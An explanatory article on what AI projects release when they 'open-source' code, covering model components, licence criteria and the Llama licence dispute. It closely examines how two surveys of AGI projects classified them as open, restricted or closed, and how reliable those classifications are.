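# Partial open-sourcing of AI code: what is released, what is kept back, and how projects are classified

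## What does an AI project release when it publishes code?

Partial open-sourcing means publishing some components of an AI system while withholding others. A company may put programs on a public site such as GitHub but keep the file that gives its model its abilities. A university group may publish papers about its system but send the software only to people who ask for it. Outsiders usually judge how open a project is by looking for its source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. Surveys of projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI) classified a project as open if anyone could download some AGI-relevant code, restricted if the project gave some out on request, and closed if it did neither. How informative these labels are depends on what the published code does, which varies widely between kinds of AI system.

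AGI here means AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction (Wang, 2007; last updated February 2026), lists several readings of "general". Many people take it to mean solving every problem that humans can solve, and on that reading large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look like the right path. Others take it to mean solving every problem that a computer could in principle solve or, as in Wang's own project NARS, being able to attempt any problem the system can represent. Researchers also disagree about methods. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, doubt that any system centred on a language model will reach human-level AGI.

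Wang describes an AGI project as typically consisting of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model of that theory in symbols or mathematics, and an implementation in software or hardware. Source code is part of the implementation, so a project can publish a long account of its theory and model without releasing any code. For example, *AGI*, a web list of projects last updated in 2009, shows a variety of research papers but no source code for Polyscheme, a framework aimed at human-level AI.

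### The parts of a system

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts, step by step, to improve the output. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides such a model into datasets, code and weights, and places it within a larger system that includes a user interface, standing instructions to the model and hardware. The table follows this division and adds a row for the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and steps as it works on a task. The paper's nearest term is "orchestration layer".

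| Component | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns, including smaller sets for specialising it and human rankings of its answers | Look for biases and errors; see what the developer rewarded |
| Data-processing code | Filters, removal of duplicates, programs that cut text into units | Judge the quality of the data; prepare other data in the same way |
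| Training code | The network's design, the settings and the training procedure, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Train a new model, given data and computers |
| Weights | The learned numbers, sometimes with snapshots from partway through training | Run the model privately, adapt it, study its internals |
| Inference code | The programs that run a finished model | Run the model more cheaply or inside another product, given weights |
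| Harness | Software that supplies context, calls tools and sequences the steps of a task | Repeat the developer's way of using the model; plug in a different one |
| Evaluation tools | Test questions, exact prompts, scoring programs | Check reported scores; test other models |
| Documentation | Papers, descriptions of the model and its data | Understand the developer's choices |

Few of these parts are of much use alone. Inference code needs weights to run, and training code needs data. Some uses are possible only when a developer releases several parts together. Basdevant and colleagues give the example of researchers who combine datasets, the network's design and data-quality checks to work out how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. Even the spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a test prompt can noticeably change a language model's score, so results are hard to repeat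 when a developer publishes the questions but not the exact prompts.

A developer can publish nearly every part of an AI project. The Allen Institute for AI did so with the first OLMo models in 2024, releasing the weights, full datasets, training code, evaluation code, training logs and more than 500 snapshots taken during training. Far more often, developers release the weights and keep back most of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls models with publicly available weights "open-weight". It says this term fits most public releases better than "open source" because their developers keep back the training code and datasets. Its example is Meta's Llama models, which were released with inference code but no training code.

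### What the licence adds

A person can have a copy of some code without having permission to use it. The usual standard for that permission is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a set of ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit body, applies to software licences. An open-source licence must let anyone redistribute the program without paying a royalty, modify it, and pass on the modified version under the same terms. It may not discriminate against persons or groups (clause 5) or fields of endeavour (clause 6), so a developer cannot bar businesses or genetics laboratories from using the program. The program must come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, which rules out deliberately obscured code and the intermediate output of a translating program. The Initiative explains that licences must allow modification because people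 who can only read a program cannot experiment with it and share the results.

Code is source-available when anyone can read or download it but its licence withholds some of these freedoms. The Open Source Initiative (2023) collected press coverage of Llama 2 from July 2023, in which some headlines used this term and others said "open-source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative objected that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the complaint about the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, saying that the newer licences still failed clauses 5 and 6 and now also excluded people in the European Union. If no licence is stated, readers can study the code but can't be sure what else the law allows. For example, the 2009 list records the Java source of CLARION, a general framework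 for cognitive experiments, as available under an "unspecified license".

A project that shares its code only on request can still be open source. The Open Source Definition requires a well-publicised way to obtain the source for no more than a reasonable copying cost, which need not be a download link. A project that sent its code to everyone who asked, under an open-source licence, would meet this standard. Any recipient could then put the code online. However, the project may not choose among applicants or make them sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is the indirect closure that clause 7 exists to prevent. A project that does either is therefore not open source, even if most applicants succeed.

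A fuller release does not always come with more permission. The BigScience collaboration released its language model BLOOM with weights, data and both kinds of code, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it below "fully open" because the licence restricts how people may use it. A developer can also put a generous licence on a very small part of a system.

### Programs that do the reasoning, and programs that produce a model

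The component list fits neural networks, but much AGI research, particularly before the rise of language models, used symbolic cognitive architectures instead. In these programs, designers lay out memories, rules of inference and ways of choosing actions, and knowledge is mostly represented as readable symbols. Soar is among the oldest. Soar's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its manual, gives the aim as an architecture for general intelligent systems and dates its use from 1983. The code is public, and the software hosting site SourceForge lists it under a BSD licence, a standard open-source licence.

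*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture as a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence. Soar works in a repeating cycle. If-then rules match the current situation and propose possible actions, called operators. Other rules compare the proposals, a fixed procedure selects one, and further rules carry it out. When the rules don't determine which operator to select, Soar opens a subproblem to find the missing knowledge. A reader can trace each of these steps in the repository.

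The Soar manual gives an example in which three blocks stand on a table and the goal is to stack them in a tower. At the start, the rules propose six moves, since each block can go on top of either of the others, and the comparison rules let Soar pick among them at random. Someone who has the rules can explain the first move completely and can change it by editing a line.

Even here, the published program is only part of the system. According to the manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until somebody adds procedural knowledge, meaning the rules for a task. The manual distinguishes the architecture, which all users share, from the "Soar program" that each user writes. A laboratory could publish the architecture and keep a valuable set of rules private. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) notes that Soar can also learn by writing new rules into its own memory,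 in effect updating its source code. An agent with long experience may therefore hold rules that no repository contains. The modules and the connections between them stay as the designers made them, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), and the rules Soar adds have the same if-then form as those its users write.

OpenCog is a second example. Its current version, Hyperon, stores knowledge and programs together in a graph named Atomspace and uses its own programming language, MeTTa. The index Ecosyste.ms lists the main repository under the open-source MIT licence, with a size of 4.77 megabytes in February 2025 and pre-alpha status. Anyone can read the mechanism that Goertzel and colleagues propose for general intelligence, but access to the code does not settle whether the mechanism produces it. The compiler of the 2009 list rated the earlier OpenCog above every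 other system he knew, but described it as a collection of parts that users could assemble into working systems only with considerable difficulty.

In a large neural network, by contrast, the code is much smaller than the weights that training produces. The code that defines the network specifies how many layers it has and how numbers pass between them, but the network can do nothing useful until it is trained. A developer's complete training software may be elaborate, with programs to spread the work over thousands of chips and to filter the data, but it is still small compared with the weights. Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, roughly 30,000 times the size of the Hyperon repository. Size is a crude measure of ability, but it does show that most of the content is in the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise describes the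 weights as capturing what the model has learned.

Weights are also harder to read and edit than Soar's rules. A programmer can delete a rule, but Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove a single piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. People who have the weights usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then test it to find out what changed.

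Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the source code of a neural network is the dataset or the model itself, and leave the question open. The answer plausibly depends on what someone wants to change. A hospital that wants a model to write better notes would start from the weights. A researcher who wants to know how the model would behave without certain text in its training data needs the data and the training code. When the Soar group publishes its code, it releases most of a proposed mechanism for intelligence, whereas a language-model developer who publishes only inference code releases the means to run a model that the reader may not have.

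### An imaginary repository

A company with a strong language model might open a public repository under the MIT licence and announce that its code is open source. The repository might contain a client library, an evaluation suite and a script for loading the model.

A client library sends a user's text to the company's servers and returns the answer. A reader can run it after obtaining an account, inspect how it formats requests, and rewrite it in another programming language. Editing the library can change how requests are sent, but the model stays on the servers, where the reader cannot inspect or change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this arrangement as API access. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

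The evaluation suite contains test questions, prompts and a scoring program. Readers can run it on any model, add harder questions, or find mistakes in the marking. It also shows which abilities the company chooses to measure. However, the company's own published scores may be difficult to check. If the company ran its tests with a private harness that let the model search files and retry failed steps, an outsider who sends the same questions through the client library may get lower scores.

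The loading script creates an empty network and copies the weights into it from a file. That file is not in the repository, so the script stops with an error. The script may still show a reader how many layers the network has and how large they are. Filling the network with random numbers would let the script run, but the network would output gibberish.

Everything in the repository is open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, and the company's announcement is accurate about those files. The repository lacks the weights, the data, the data-processing and training code, and the harness. If the company uploaded the weights under a permissive licence, the model would become open-weight. The reader could then run it offline, fine-tune it and examine its internals, but still wouldn't know what it had learned from or how. The training code would show how the company produced the model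 and would let a reader with suitable data and enough computers train another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

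## How did surveys of AGI projects decide which were open?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, has published two surveys that sorted AGI projects by whether they shared their code. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72. The surveys also covered each project's type of institution, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size.

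Earlier surveys of AGI compared the technical designs of selected projects. Baum tried to list every active project and collect facts that would matter to policymakers. In a letter to the institute's readers, Baum wrote that research on the risks of AGI had been largely disconnected from what developers were doing. The survey covered source code because people disagreed about whether AGI developers should share it. Ben Goertzel, who leads OpenCog, favoured open-source development, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that shared code could tighten the race to build AGI first. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this debate would benefit from data on how much AGI research was open in practice.

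### Which projects counted

For the 2017 survey, Baum went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists of projects, according to the institute's summary. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 team updated these searches and added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub and suggestions from readers. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader.

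Both surveys relied entirely on public information, such as papers, project websites and news articles, so they could not include projects with no public presence. The 2020 team searched only in English. It also found six projects that had been active by 2017 but had no public website until later. The institute therefore treats its totals as minimum figures.

A project counted as active if it had made some visible update within a three-year period (2018 to 2020 in the later survey). A blog post was enough, since a team might do its technical work in private. The project also had to be working towards AGI, so Fitzgerald and colleagues set aside another 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. They suspected that some used the term to attract attention.

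The largest exclusion was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and including them all would have dominated the results and shown little except that many people worked on deep learning. OpenAI and DeepMind, which both stated that they aimed at AGI, are on the list. Google Brain, another research group at Google, is not, because the survey classed it as focused on narrow AI. A search of seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, found no AGI projects.

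The totals therefore leave out much of the research that might lead to AGI. Researchers disagreed about whether AGI could come from deep learning, and the authors acknowledged that the field would look substantially different if it could. They collected their data mainly between June and September 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their list has many cognitive architectures, such as Soar and OpenCog, but few developers of large language models.

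### The rule for classifying a project

The 2020 survey labels its three classes "yes", "restricted" and "no", which correspond to open, restricted and closed here. To classify a project, a researcher works through these steps:

1. Look for AGI-relevant code that anyone can download. If there is any, the project is open.
2. If there is none, check whether the project offers any AGI-relevant code on request. If it does, the project is restricted.
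3. If it does not, the project is closed, even if it publishes other code.

The surveys give each project one class, based on its most accessible AGI-relevant code. A project that puts one module online and sends out ten more on request is open. Code unrelated to AGI doesn't count, so a company with a busy GitHub page can still be closed. For example, Fitzgerald and colleagues found GitHub pages for the Apollo Program for AGI, a project in Montréal, but classified it as closed because they saw no AGI code on those pages.

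The survey calls this attribute "open-source", but its rule classifies projects by how people can access the code and does not mention licences. A project with downloadable code therefore counts as open even if its licence forbids commercial use, which the Open Source Definition does not allow. A project that emails open-source code to everyone who asks counts only as restricted.

Whoever applies the rule must also judge what counts as "AGI-relevant", and the survey warns that different people may produce somewhat different results. It cites evidence for each project in its appendices and invites readers to make their own interpretations. Such checking is useful because the survey is a technical report, a format that the institute says does not necessarily go through peer review.

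Baum appears to have used the same rule in 2017. The later paper describes changes in the treatment of five of the seven attributes, but lists none for open source. It also revises 46 classifications from the 2017 survey, across all attributes. Only one of these revisions concerns openness, and the paper attributes it to a change in the project, not to a new method or an earlier mistake.

### The totals, and why the open share fell

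Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely for their 2020 survey than Baum had, so a direct comparison with his 45 projects would have been misleading. They therefore compiled an updated list for 2017, which added projects he had missed. The percentages in the table are based on their counts.

| Set of projects | Open | Restricted | Closed | Total | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2017, original list | 25 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 56% |
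| Active in 2017, updated list | 32 | 3 | 35 | 70 | 46% |
| Active in 2020 | 33 | 5 | 34 | 72 | 46% |

The open share of AGI projects in 2020 was almost exactly the same as in the updated list for 2017. That list adds 25 projects to the original 2017 survey, of which seven were open and 18 were closed, and this lowers the open share for that year from 56% to 46%. The institute's summary of the 2020 survey describes its projects as "less open-source" than those in the 2017 survey, but the difference comes from the added projects and doesn't show that developers had started to withdraw their code.

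Subtracting the original totals from the updated ones shows that 21 of the 25 extra projects were private corporations, meaning for-profit companies without publicly traded stock. All but one belonged to the survey's two smallest size classes, roughly 15 or fewer full-time staff. Baum's sources in 2017 were mainly academic, so a start-up that never published a paper could easily be missing from them. Crunchbase made such companies easier to find. The authors suggest that many of them keep their code private for commercial reasons, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

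Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects became inactive and 15 new ones started, but the share that were open stayed almost the same. The 2020 survey concluded that there had been no significant change. The evidence for this is better for the 33 projects that were active in both years and included in the original survey, because researchers classified them twice, three years apart. The other 24 projects active in both years were not examined until 2020. If a company had published code for one of these in 2017 and removed it before anyone looked, the researchers might have classified the project as closed in both years.

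The result can also sound different depending on whether one counts restricted projects with open ones. In 2020, slightly under half of the projects were open, but 38 of the 72 were either open or restricted, meaning they shared at least some AGI-relevant code with outsiders.

### Universities and companies

Openness differs more clearly between types of institution than over time. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the number of open and restricted projects at each type of institution, and subtracting these from the total gives the number of closed projects.

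| Institution | Open | Restricted | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 11 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Private corporation | 14 | 1 | 24 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Government | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No institution | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Four open projects appear in two rows because they belong to two types of institution, so the rows add up to more than 72. Soar, for example, counts as both academic and private because a spin-off company works on it alongside the University of Michigan.

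Almost three-quarters of the academic projects were open, compared with just over a third of those at private corporations. The survey suggests that academic projects may tend to be more collaborative, and notes that their members often have links to other projects. Private corporations still had more open projects in total, because they had many more projects. The smaller groups contained only a handful of projects, so classifying one or two differently would noticeably change their figures.

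Most of the seven projects without an institution were open, but this may partly reflect the search method. Several of them turned up on GitHub, which exists largely for sharing code. A person working alone who kept everything on a private computer would have been much harder to find.

The restricted projects had different reasons for their policies. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, and Drayker, a Brazilian project, hoped to build a community of collaborators. Cyc, a commercial project in Texas that began in 1984, used access to its code to attract customers. The survey classifies all three as restricted because outsiders had to ask for the code.

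### What a single label leaves out

The rule counts a project as open whether it publishes one relevant file or a complete system. Suppose two groups each build a cognitive architecture. One publishes the whole program, the rules it uses for particular tasks, and its tests. The other publishes only the procedure for choosing actions and keeps the memory and learning systems private. Each would count as one open project, although an outsider could run the first group's system and try to improve it, but could study only one step of the second group's.

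Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that what the 38 open and restricted projects shared was "not necessarily the project's entire corpus of code", especially for the latest version. A developer could publish an old version and keep working on a much better one in private. They added that some projects did share everything, but the survey's totals don't separate these from the rest.

The rule also doesn't cover model weights. A neural-network project that published its training code but withheld the trained model would count as open. On a strict reading, a project that released its weights without any code would count as closed, even though outsiders could do more with its release. This matters much more for large language models than for systems like Soar.

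"Closed" also covers several situations. A company may have a large private codebase, a researcher may have published a theory but not yet written any software, or the authors may have missed a repository. They report that they could not find code online for the 34 closed projects, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the developers that they had released none.

Each project counts once, whatever its size. The smallest projects appeared to be individuals' hobbies, and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. The 46% of projects that were open is therefore a poor guide to the share of AGI research that was open, since a few large organisations may have done much of the work.

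Fitzgerald and colleagues described their survey as only the second of AGI projects, and no later survey appears to have repeated the classification. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022 and found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. It covered papers from one country rather than projects worldwide, so it does not update the counts of open, restricted and closed projects.

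## Why did similar projects land in different classes?

DeepMind and Baidu had both published code on GitHub by 2020, and both said they were working towards general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues nevertheless classified DeepMind as open and Baidu Research as closed. They judged that none of the code Baidu had released was AGI code. For DeepMind, they cited its GitHub account and a list of open-source research on its website, but didn't name any program they considered relevant to AGI.

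The survey's main appendix has an entry for each of the 72 projects, including a line on source code. Comparing these lines turns up more pairs like DeepMind and Baidu. Some differences come from judgements about relevance. Others depend on when the authors looked, whether they looked at a project or its parent company, how much code they considered enough, and what outsiders had to do to get it.

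| Project | Class | What the entry records about its code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Open | Links to its GitHub account and a list of open-source research |
| OpenAI | Open | Link to its GitHub account |
| CommAI (Facebook) | Open | Link to one repository, a training environment |
| Intelligent Artifacts | Open | Some public code; the AGI platform requires an account |
| LIDA | Restricted | Download after registration; commercial use requires a commercial licence |
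| Cyc | Restricted | Openly available from 2001 to 2017; now requires a licence |
| Human Brain Project | Restricted | Account holders may get additional resources |
| Big Mother | Restricted | Members get additional resources |
| Drayker | Restricted | No code on GitHub; account holders may get additional resources |
| Apollo Program for AGI | Closed | GitHub pages without AGI code |
| DeepBrainz | Closed | GitHub profile without code |
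| Baidu Research | Closed | Some open-source work, but not AGI |
| Tencent AI Lab | Closed | Some open-source work, but not its AGI |
| Uber AI Labs | Closed | GitHub profile that does not appear to include its AGI |
| Microsoft Research AI | Closed | No explanation |

### Which public code counted

Six of the 34 closed projects had GitHub pages that were found but discounted. DeepBrainz, an Indian company, had a profile for a project named Universal AI, and Susaro, a small company in New York, had its own page, but neither page contained any code. The Apollo Program for AGI had two repositories. One has a name ending in "github.io", the form GitHub uses for hosting websites, so it probably contained no AGI code.

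Baidu, Tencent and Uber published software, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had to decide whether any of it was for AGI. None of the three companies had a clearly separate AGI programme. Baidu Research had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, but by 2020 this did not seem to be a significant theme. Tencent AI Lab didn't list AGI as a research interest. It apparently entered the survey because Tencent had reported in 2019 that an AI agent that beat leading players of a video game would eventually help the company develop AGI. Uber AI Labs began with Uber's purchase of Geometric Intelligence, a start-up with ideas about how AGI could learn from less data than deep learning requires. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no AGI code among the three companies' releases, though they were slightly less definite about Uber.

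The survey does not appear to have sorted through DeepMind's and OpenAI's code this way, though its entries may just not show it. There is a reasonable case for treating these two differently. Both organisations said their purpose was to build AGI, so almost any research program they published could count as part of that work, while most of the software at Baidu, which runs a search engine, has nothing to do with AGI. However, the survey does not make this argument, and judging code by its publisher's aims would have the awkward result that if DeepMind and Baidu published the same image-recognition program, only DeepMind would count as open.

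Vicarious and SingularityNET received the same treatment as DeepMind. Vicarious, a San Francisco company, planned to automate increasingly general tasks with robots until it reached AGI. Its entry links to the company's GitHub account and gives no further explanation. SingularityNET was building an online market in which AI programs could work together, and expected AGI to emerge from their coordination. Software for running such a market is relevant to AGI if that expectation is right, but is otherwise closer to software for an online shop. The entry links to the project's whole GitHub account, so readers can't tell whether the classification was based on the market software or something else.

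Altogether, 14 of the 33 open entries cite only general pages of this kind rather than a particular program or download page. This matters little when an account exists for one project, as OpenCog's does. But when an organisation has many lines of research, a link to its whole account shows that it published code, not that the code mattered for AGI.

### How little code was enough

A project counted as open in the survey if some of its AGI-relevant code was public, regardless of how much of the whole system that code represented. CommAI was a project at Facebook AI Research that aimed to develop general-purpose agents, programs that could help people with a wide range of everyday tasks. The evidence for its openness is a single repository, CommAI-env, a training environment that sets tasks for a learning program and responds to what it does. Other researchers could use it to train and test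 their own agents, and GoodAI, a Czech company also in the survey, used CommAI in a public competition. A stricter reader might not count the repository, because a training environment is not itself a general agent.

Intelligent Artifacts, an American company that claimed to have built "a true AGI" named Genie, is harder to defend as an open project. Fitzgerald and colleagues found some of its code on GitHub and on Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, but noted that the AGI platform required an account. The Bitbucket repository is named "geniesdk-python". "SDK" usually stands for software development kit, a set of tools for connecting other programs to a product. If the repository contained such a kit, outsiders could see how to send requests to Genie but not how Genie worked. The company would then have been classed as open because it released connecting software, while LIDA, which let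 people download its framework after they registered, was classed as only restricted.

AIXI raises a different difficulty because nobody can publish a working copy of it. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University devised it as a mathematical account of the most intelligent possible agent, which would need infinite computing power. Researchers have written approximate versions, and the paper classifies AIXI as open because of one of them. That version is in a repository named "aixijs" on someone else's GitHub account, with a corresponding page on Hutter's website. The classification seems fair, since the approximations are the only AIXI code there could be, but "open" means something quite different for Soar, where outsiders can download the architecture itself.

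### Where one project ends and another begins

An organisation's class can also depend on how the survey divides it into projects. In 2017, Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montréal company that wanted to build machines able to read and reason like people. The survey classifies Maluuba as open, with a link to its GitHub account, and lists it among the projects that had become inactive by 2020. Maluuba's staff joined Microsoft Research AI, which the survey classifies as closed. Microsoft therefore had one open project and one closed project in the 2017 data, but only the closed one in 2020.

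Fitzgerald and colleagues state that the websites they cite were active when they collected their data, so Maluuba's code was still available from its account when they classified its successor as closed. They may have decided that code from a dissolved company did not belong to the new group, or that the new group's AGI work was something else. They don't say in the Microsoft entry whether they considered the code.

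The Blue Brain project and the Human Brain Project are an even closer pair. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne led both, and they shared a strategy of simulating brains on computers. The survey classified Blue Brain as open because it had a GitHub account. It classified the Human Brain Project, a European consortium with 140 participating institutions, as restricted because people had to request an account to obtain additional resources. At least one of those institutions has probably put relevant code online, but the survey's rule for openness does not cover whether such code should count as the consortium's own.

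The authors did set boundaries for other attributes. When they recorded a project's goals, they ignored statements by its parent organisation. When they estimated the size of an organisation that also did non-AGI work, they tried to measure only the AGI part. They gave no such instruction for source code, and their practice varied. The entries for Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs refer to the parent companies' GitHub accounts, but the entry for DeepMind refers to DeepMind's own account, not Google's.

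Counting related projects separately can also raise the number of open ones. Patrick Hammer, a research assistant in Pei Wang's group at Temple University, created ANSNA as a variation on Wang's NARS. The survey counts them as two open projects. It also counts OpenCog and SingularityNET separately, although Ben Goertzel led both and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. Treating each pair as one project would give 31 open projects out of 70, or 44%, slightly below the published 46%.

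### Downloading, registering and asking

The restricted class contains only five projects, but their conditions of access had little in common. LIDA, a cognitive architecture from the University of Memphis, required people to register before downloading its code. It arguably fits the survey's definitions of both open and restricted, since the code was available online, but only to people who had asked for access. It is unclear from the entry whether the university accepted everyone who filled in a form, which would make access little different in practice from GitHub, or had staff review each application, which would make "restricted" the better description.

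Cyc required a licence from a company that sold services based on the software. Applicants might have had to negotiate terms or pay, so the licence was probably a greater obstacle than LIDA's registration.

It is unclear whether outsiders could get code from the other three restricted projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that members of Big Mother had access to "additional resources", and that account holders at Drayker and the Human Brain Project might have. These resources could be source code, documents, data or the use of a computing platform. Drayker's public GitHub repositories contained no code, and neither did those of DeepBrainz and Susaro. Drayker differs from these two closed projects only in that its account holders might have been able to get more. The Human Brain Project had expressed concern that militaries might put open-source code to harmful uses, but Fitzgerald and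 colleagues don't connect this concern with its account requirement.

Some projects had both public and restricted material. Cerenaut Research, a small Australian company, put some of its AGI code on GitHub and offered further material from its joint projects on request. The survey classifies it as open because of its public code, so the five projects classified as restricted are not the only ones that shared some material only on request.

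### When code appeared or disappeared

A project's class also depended on when it was surveyed. Cyc was openly available from 2001 until 2017, so a survey in 2010 would presumably have classified it as open. The 2020 survey classified it as restricted and records no change from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2017 survey, so the earlier classification must have been the same. Cyc had been openly available for much of the period that the 2017 data cover, but its class reflected the newer policy. The 2020 entry for Cyc mentions this change, which may be the clearest case of an AGI project withdrawing its code, but the surveys' classifications and totals do not reflect it.

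Withdrawing code is also difficult once other people have copies. For Cyc's change of policy, the authors cite a file in a repository named "opencyc" on an individual's GitHub account. If that repository held a working copy, outsiders could still download an older version of Cyc in 2020. The rule does not specify whether a copy on someone else's account counts. The authors accepted such a copy for AIXI but apparently not for Cyc, where the company had ended open access.

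NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, moved the other way, from closed in 2017 to open in 2020. It is the only project whose openness the authors revised between the two surveys. They cite its GitHub account but don't say what the company had added.

A project can also stay open without releasing anything new. By 2020 Brandon Rohrer's Robot Brain Project had not recently updated its repository, although he remained active on Twitter. Alice in Wonderland, a Swedish project in the 2017 data, had last updated its repository in 2015. Both were classed as open because their old code was still online. Classifying them this way is sensible for finding out what AGI code people can obtain, but less useful for finding out whether developers still choose to publish.

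### Do the doubtful cases change the results?

These judgements affect how many projects count as open. A strict reader might want better evidence that DeepMind, OpenAI, CommAI and Intelligent Artifacts are open. Moving these four out of the open class reduces the open share from 33 of 72 projects (46%) to 29 (40%). A generous reader might keep them and also accept the public code of Baidu, Tencent and Uber as enough to call those projects open, which raises the total to 36 (50%).

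| | As published | Strict test | Generous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 33 of 72 open | 29 of 72 | 36 of 72 |
| Four largest projects | 3 of 4 open | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Public corporations | 2 of 6 open | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Private corporations | 14 of 39 open | 12 of 39 | 14 of 39 |
| Academic projects | 11 of 15 open | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

These tests show only which results depend on judgements that the entries don't explain, not that those results are wrong. DeepMind's account may well have contained programs that any AGI researcher would have thought relevant, and a careful search of Baidu's account might have found none.

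The overall share of open projects is fairly stable, at between two-fifths and half on either test. The contrast between universities and private companies also holds, since none of the doubtful cases is an academic project. The finding that openness did not change between 2017 and 2020 holds too. DeepMind, OpenAI and CommAI were already on the 2017 list as open projects, and Intelligent Artifacts, which dates from 2010, was probably on the updated version of that list. Without these four, the open share for 2017 would be 28 of 70, which is also 40%.

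The results for the largest organisations are much less certain. Of the survey's four largest projects (Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI), three are open in the published classification, but only Blue Brain remains open on the strict test. For public corporations, the number of open projects can be anything from none to five out of six. These classifications therefore can't reliably show whether big technology companies were sharing their AGI code in 2020.

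Classification is most uncertain for large companies because they publish many programs for many purposes, which calls for more judgement. Five of the open projects, including He4o in China and Binary Neurons Network in Russia, belonged to no institution and had their own repositories, so there was no parent company to consider or unrelated software to exclude. Large companies may also have done much of the research, in which case the most important projects are the hardest to classify.

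### Would two people have classified the projects the same way?

Researchers who sort material into classes often check their method by having two people do it independently. They could simply report how often the two agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each called about half of the projects open and half closed, without reading anything, would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

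kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the two people agreed on everything, and 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two people each classify the 72 projects and each end up with 33 open, 5 restricted and 34 closed. They agree on 62 projects. On five others, the first person chose open and the second closed, and on the remaining five it was the other way round. Kappa then takes three steps:

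1. The observed agreement is 62 ÷ 72, or 0.861.
2. The chance agreement comes from the totals. Each person called 33 of 72 projects open, so unrelated choices would coincide on "open" for (33 ÷ 72)², or 0.210, of the projects. The same calculation gives 0.005 for restricted and 0.223 for closed, which makes 0.438 altogether.
3. Kappa is (0.861 − 0.438) ÷ (1 − 0.438), or about 0.75.

After correcting for chance, the two people reached about three-quarters of the possible agreement. They disagreed about ten projects, yet they would have published identical totals, with 46% of projects open. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the individual classifications are reliable.

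Kappa gives every project equal weight, so it would be the same whether the ten disputed projects were all hobbies or included DeepMind and OpenAI. It also measures how consistently the two people classified projects, not how accurately. If both assumed that any AI company with a GitHub account was open, they would agree very well and could both be wrong.

Fitzgerald and colleagues report no measure of agreement between raters, such as kappa, in their methods and results, and they do not say that two people classified each project independently. The nearest substitute is the comparison with the 2017 survey. Of the 33 projects in both surveys, 32 kept the same class for openness. This is not an independent check, because Seth Baum worked on both surveys and the 2020 team started from the earlier entries. The team would probably have noticed a new GitHub account more readily than a questionable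 judgement inherited from 2017.

Fitzgerald and colleagues called their method "fundamentally interpretive" and presented the results as one take on AGI research. Some classifications were clear-cut, such as a university being an academic institution, but others required interpretation, including which projects counted as AGI research. On the survey's web page, they also cautioned that a project's actual attributes may differ from those in published information. They considered the projects' stated goals especially open to interpretation and advised readers to treat those results more loosely. They gave no comparable warning about the source code results, although those for large companies arguably needed one.

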